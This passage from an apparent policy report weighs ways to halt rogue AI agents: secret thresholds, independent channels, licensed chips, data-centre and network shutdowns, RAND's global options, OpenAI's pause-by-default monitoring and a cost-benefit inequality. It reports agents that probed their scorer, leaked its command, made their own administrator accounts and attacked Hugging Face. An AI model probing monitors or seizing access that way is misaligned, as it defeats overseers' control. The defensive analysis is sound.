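### Secrecy, separate channels and physical limits

People who think that emergency powers could still work against a planning opponent have several replies, and some are much stronger than others.

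One option is to keep the threshold secret or change it from time to time, so that an opponent could not be sure of staying just below it. But governments would then have to accept a halt without being able to check that the rule justified it, and WHO's experience in 2009 suggests that secrecy damages trust.

A large group of agents might also discover the rule by experiment. Some of the July agents tried to find out how the scorer worked by arranging for information to reach the message board after their own runs had ended. Most of these attempts failed, but on 11 July one revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The group lost only one agent with each failure, often one with little computing time left.

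Secrecy would probably still gain some time. Even after days on the problem, the agents were wrong about what the scorer checked. A sensible compromise would be to publish the legal criteria for a halt and say who may order one, but keep the monitoring systems' exact settings secret. An independent inspector could see those settings and check afterwards whether a halt followed the published rules.

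Separate communication channels are cheaper and less controversial. Responders would use telephones or radios that do not depend on the affected network, and would call back to confirm any important order, as the revised American airspace plan requires. For the same reason, their AI analysis tools should not run on the model under suspicion. OpenAI similarly recommends, based on the July attack, several independent controls for each purpose, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once.

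A separate channel helps only if people use it under pressure. A tired official could easily make the same mistake as the agent that trusted an unchecked signature, so staff would need regular practice with the real equipment. A channel that connects ten countries also has many more users than one that connects a control centre with its regional offices, and any user could leak its details.

OpenAI is working on another protection that would automatically end a test if the staff it alerts do not respond within a short time. An opponent that silenced the staff would then cause a halt instead of preventing one. This is a good rule for an experiment that the company can repeat next week, but it would be dangerous for a national network, because anyone who wanted a shutdown would only have to cut off the people in charge.

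Physical limits on computing are, in principle, the strongest safeguard against a hazard that can adapt. Gruetzemacher argues that people do not have to outwit a superintelligent system if their safeguards, such as chips that work only with cryptographic authorisation, rest on physical and mathematical limits that the system cannot get around. Axios reports that CNAS proposed chips of this kind in 2024, which would stop running without a valid operating licence.

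If the licences had to be renewed regularly, the time limit would start to help the responders. When a licence ran out, the chips would stop, and the AI system would need a renewal from people who might refuse. Nobody would need to find the system first if it was running on licensed chips.

The proposal has serious practical problems. CNAS says that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with the chips would have to coordinate. The licences would not cover the many chips already in use without them, or household devices. Whoever issued the licences could also switch off much of another country's computing, and the US and China would hardly allow a foreign body that power. An AI system that stole the means of issuing licences could renew its own, much as the July agents created their own administrator accounts.

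Governments could start with simpler physical measures, such as a switch in each large data centre that staff operate by hand and that no software can override. This would need no new chips or foreign control, but each switch would stop only the machines in its own building, and only if somebody there was willing to use it.

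## Where an AI network halt would act and what it would cost

In all three precedents, the authorities had a control point, even if in an epidemic it was only their own borders, and whatever they stopped could usually wait somewhere fairly safe. Both conditions hold reasonably well for AI agents on one company's servers, but not for agents spread over many networks.

### Control points and safe states

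| What the authorities stop | Control point | Safe state | What gets worse during the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft over the US | The Command Center, whose orders reached nearly every pilot | On the ground, if there are enough runways within reach | Passengers are stranded and airlines lose money |
| US share trading | One breach message that every stock exchange follows | Investors keep their shares, and prices can wait | People who need cash cannot sell |
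| Travel during an epidemic | Each government, at its own borders | Travellers stay where they are | The virus keeps spreading inside each country |
| AI agents on one developer's servers | The developer | The computers stand idle | Research falls behind and customers lose a service |
| AI agents on many networks | None | None for the services that share those networks | Hospitals, banks and shops lose their connections |

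An epidemic is the closest match to a spreading AI system. Closing a border protects one country at most, and the virus keeps spreading while the border is closed.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who say that somebody could simply switch an AI off are assuming that somebody can find the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Even then, the shutdown may stop only one part of a larger process. If an agent has already passed instructions to another company's software, switching off the agent's own server will not recall them.

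Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI system needs to survive: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities and electric power. A system operating worldwide would need all five, though some of them might be enough to sustain it in one region. The list is roughly in order of the collateral damage from shutting each one down. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no robots or factories of their own, because people built and maintained the computers for them. A halt in the near future would therefore act mainly on computers, networks and electricity.

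### A network with no central switch

The internet is made up of independently run networks whose operators, which may be internet providers, universities or cloud companies, agree to carry each other's traffic. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) puts the number of networks at about 200,000. Each network uses a shared set of rules, the border gateway protocol, to announce which addresses it can reach to its neighbours, which pass the information on. If one route fails, traffic usually finds another. This makes the internet resilient to accidents, but it also means that nobody can shut it down the way the Command Center shut down American airspace.

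### Five places to act

A developer can stop its own agents without asking anyone, and it bears most of the cost. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This was expensive for the company but did not cut hospitals off from their records. OpenAI is also developing tools to find and halt every test of a given type across the company, but they would not reach a copy running on somebody else's computer.

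Shutting down an AI system confined to data centres is relatively straightforward technically, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). If the system has spread to personal computers, shutting it down is much harder and may not be feasible.

The legal power to close a data centre is a separate problem. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers acquire this power for AI emergencies. ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* gives the text, which covers either a whole data centre or only the AI systems in it. The second option is useful because other customers may depend on the same building. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords.

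A halt may have to either close one data centre or restrict a large part of a country's computing. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident is unlikely to involve only two or three sites, because a system that has spread beyond one has probably spread widely.

A national government can order internet providers to disconnect. Egypt's government did this in January 2011, and almost the whole country lost access for about five days. A few companies carried most of Egypt's traffic, which made the order easier to enforce than it would be in a country with hundreds of providers. Vermeer notes that industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control all rely on the internet, so a full disconnection would do harm in many places at once. Dividing the network into sections would do less harm because hospitals and power stations could stay connected to each other, but engineers would have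 to prepare the divisions beforehand.

Governments could also cut the links between countries. Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of intercontinental traffic, and over 600 are in service or planned. Closing a country's links would make it harder for copies of an AI to enter or leave, but would not affect those already inside. Either country can close a link without the other's consent, so frightened governments are most likely to act alone at this level, much as they do with travel bans. Closing links would also disrupt neighbouring countries whose traffic uses them.

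Every computer needs electricity, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the US could cut an AI system's power quickly and lawfully. They consider the case in which a power cut would be most useful, which is a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Data centres can also keep running on their own backup power after losing their grid connection, as happened in two recent events.

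Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, describes a US emergency order that allows a power distributor to direct large customers to their backup supplies. That protects the grid, but the data centre keeps running, so an order to stop an AI system would have to bind the data centre's operator as well as the electricity company.

A wider blackout would first harm people it wasn't aimed at, because most homes have no backup generator. It might work better against AI copies on household devices once the devices' batteries ran out, but by then it would also threaten people who depend on medical equipment.

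Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The shootdown order of 2001 suggests that this is a fair criticism of much of the debate about emergency powers.

### RAND's assessment of global options

Vermeer examines what the US might do alone and at short notice against an AI system that had spread worldwide and threatened human survival or the continuity of government. One option is to shut down the internet, and the paper considers three ways to do it.

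If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US would need to control almost all of them at the same time, and many are probably based abroad. Automatic monitoring at other networks might also detect the change and reverse it.

Disabling the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses, might hinder the responders more than the AI, because a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly, while few people know them. The system looks like an easier target because only twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the US. However, many other servers keep copies of the records, so it would take about a day for most look-ups to fail.

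Crews could instead disconnect the exchange points where networks meet. More than 1,000 exist, but a small number carry a very large share of the traffic. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites and private links between companies would still work, and Vermeer considers it impossible to complete a physical disconnection quickly enough to be useful.

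None of these methods would remove the AI from the computers it had already reached. People would have to find and delete it without using the internet themselves.

Another option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. The pulse is strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. To cover a tenth of the world's land, the US would need roughly 150 explosions:

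(10 percent × 150 million km²) / 100,000 km² = 150

Buildings would shield many of the computers. A building with metal siding and no windows, for example, weakens the field tenfold. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI recovered faster than people did, the attack would make matters worse.

The last option is to use other AI against the rogue system. Vermeer describes a program that would hunt the rogue system, and "digital vermin" that would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power it needs. Designers would want a way to turn the vermin off afterwards, but the rogue system might find and use it first. Vermeer rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

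This preliminary study of an extreme case deliberately excludes local measures such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres, so it does not show that they would fail. It suggests that authorities would probably prefer these measures if they could identify specific targets. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed the paper and later built on it, so the agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation.

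One of the paper's conclusions supports advance agreement. Vermeer excluded options that would require long talks during a crisis, and notes that more would be available if partners had already held those talks. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run in four sessions, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants judged existing capabilities insufficient and wanted a detailed plan beforehand. The exercise adds fairly weak support, because Vermeer also co-wrote that report and people in a simulated crisis will nearly always wish they had a plan.

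### Pausing unless the alarm proves false

At the level of a single company, OpenAI now has a rule that makes stopping the default. OpenAI describes how it works:

1. Automatic detectors check the model's internal activity at every step as it produces text.
2. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after it has picked up the activity.
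4. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the last step is a call for an immediate pause, so about an hour could pass between detection and the halt. The monitoring is mandatory for tests and one important kind of training, in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. It adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

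The default matters because somebody always has to act on incomplete information. If staff need a good reason to stop, doubt, a missed detail or reluctance to annoy colleagues will leave the agents running, whereas the same weaknesses lead to a pause if staff need a good reason to continue. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue despite a genuine alert. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as serious enough, they would have had to show that it was false to keep the test running, which they could not have done.

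OpenAI's staff apply the rule to the company's own systems, and nobody outside it can make them pause. Half an hour is very little time to investigate an unfamiliar incident, so a serious alarm would often lead to a halt whether or not it was real, which is tolerable only where a halt does little harm.

### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple inequality shows why the default should depend on the cost. A halt is worthwhile when

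p × B > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, B is the harm that the halt would prevent if it is, and C is the cost of the halt. Dividing both sides by B gives the lowest chance that would justify acting:

p > C / B

The table uses invented numbers, in arbitrary units, for a halt that would prevent 1,000 units of harm.

| Invented example | Cost (C) | Halt if the chance of a real alarm is above |
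|---|---|---|
| Pause one company's test | 1 | 0.1 percent |
| Close one data centre | 20 | 2 percent |
| Disconnect a national network | 200 | 20 percent |
| Shut down a national power grid | 1,500 | Never |

If a pause costs 1, staff should pause even if they think the alarm is almost certainly false, but if it costs 200, they need much better evidence. Shutting down the grid would do more harm than it prevented even if everyone knew the alarm was real.

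Gruetzemacher's rule for moving up a class compares the harm from the incident with the harm from the response. The inequality also accounts for officials' uncertainty about whether the alarm is real. If they think there is a 20 percent chance that it is, the harm the response would prevent has to be more than five times the harm it would cause.

B covers only the harm the halt would prevent. If disconnecting the national network had an even chance of stopping the AI, B would fall from 1,000 to 500, and the threshold would rise from 20 to 40 percent. Officials should also ask what a wider halt adds to a narrower one. Suppose closing a data centre would already prevent 900 of the 1,000 units. Disconnecting the network as well would prevent only another 100 at a cost of 200, so it would not be worth doing even if the alarm were certainly real.

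The cost of a halt includes recovery, which in November 2026 took far longer than the ground stop itself. That cost depends on preparation. Gruetzemacher recommends making food, medicine and power supplies more resilient, so that leaders would be readier to order a shutdown when they needed one. In the inequality, this lowers C and therefore the probability at which a halt is justified. Gruetzemacher adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI system from trying to take control.

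Even halts that cause little disruption can do harm if they are frequent. If staff paused a test at every alarm with a 0.1 percent chance of being real, about 999 of every 1,000 pauses would be unnecessary. The calculated benefits would equal the disruption, but people who had seen hundreds of false alarms might stop taking alarms seriously.

The inequality is least reliable for the most drastic measures, because nobody has good estimates of p or B for a catastrophe that has never happened. If an official put the harm at 1,000,000 units, a national disconnection costing 200 units would seem justified at a chance of only 0.02 percent. Almost any halt would pass that test, and nobody can distinguish a 0.02 percent chance from a 0.002 percent chance in the first hours of an incident. For large halts, an agreement should therefore also require specific evidence, such as confirmation from two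 independent organisations that the system is copying itself.

### What governments could authorise in advance

Pauses within one company are the easiest to authorise in advance because the company can reverse them, and the losses are small and fall mostly on the company whose agents caused the alarm. Governments could require developers on their territory to pause by default, as OpenAI says it now does, and let inspectors check that they comply.

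Halting the AI systems in a single data centre is a reasonable next step if the operator can do it without cutting off other users. A named duty officer could have the power to order a halt of a few hours, with a quick review afterwards. The law would have to require in advance that the operator obey the order and not switch to backup power.

Pausing a national network would do too much harm to happen by default or on one duty officer's decision. Governments could still agree in advance where to divide the networks, what evidence they would need and which named people would decide. They could also authorise narrower steps in advance, such as blocking the agent's known addresses. A country's own leaders should still decide at the time whether to fully disconnect the country, its international links or its power supply.

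These limits would still allow a halt across borders. If copies of an agent were running in data centres in three countries, a duty officer in each country could close the site there under national law after one shared alert, without needing authority over the others. This would work only while the copies were in places the officers could identify. Once copies had spread to household devices, only the more expensive measures would be left.
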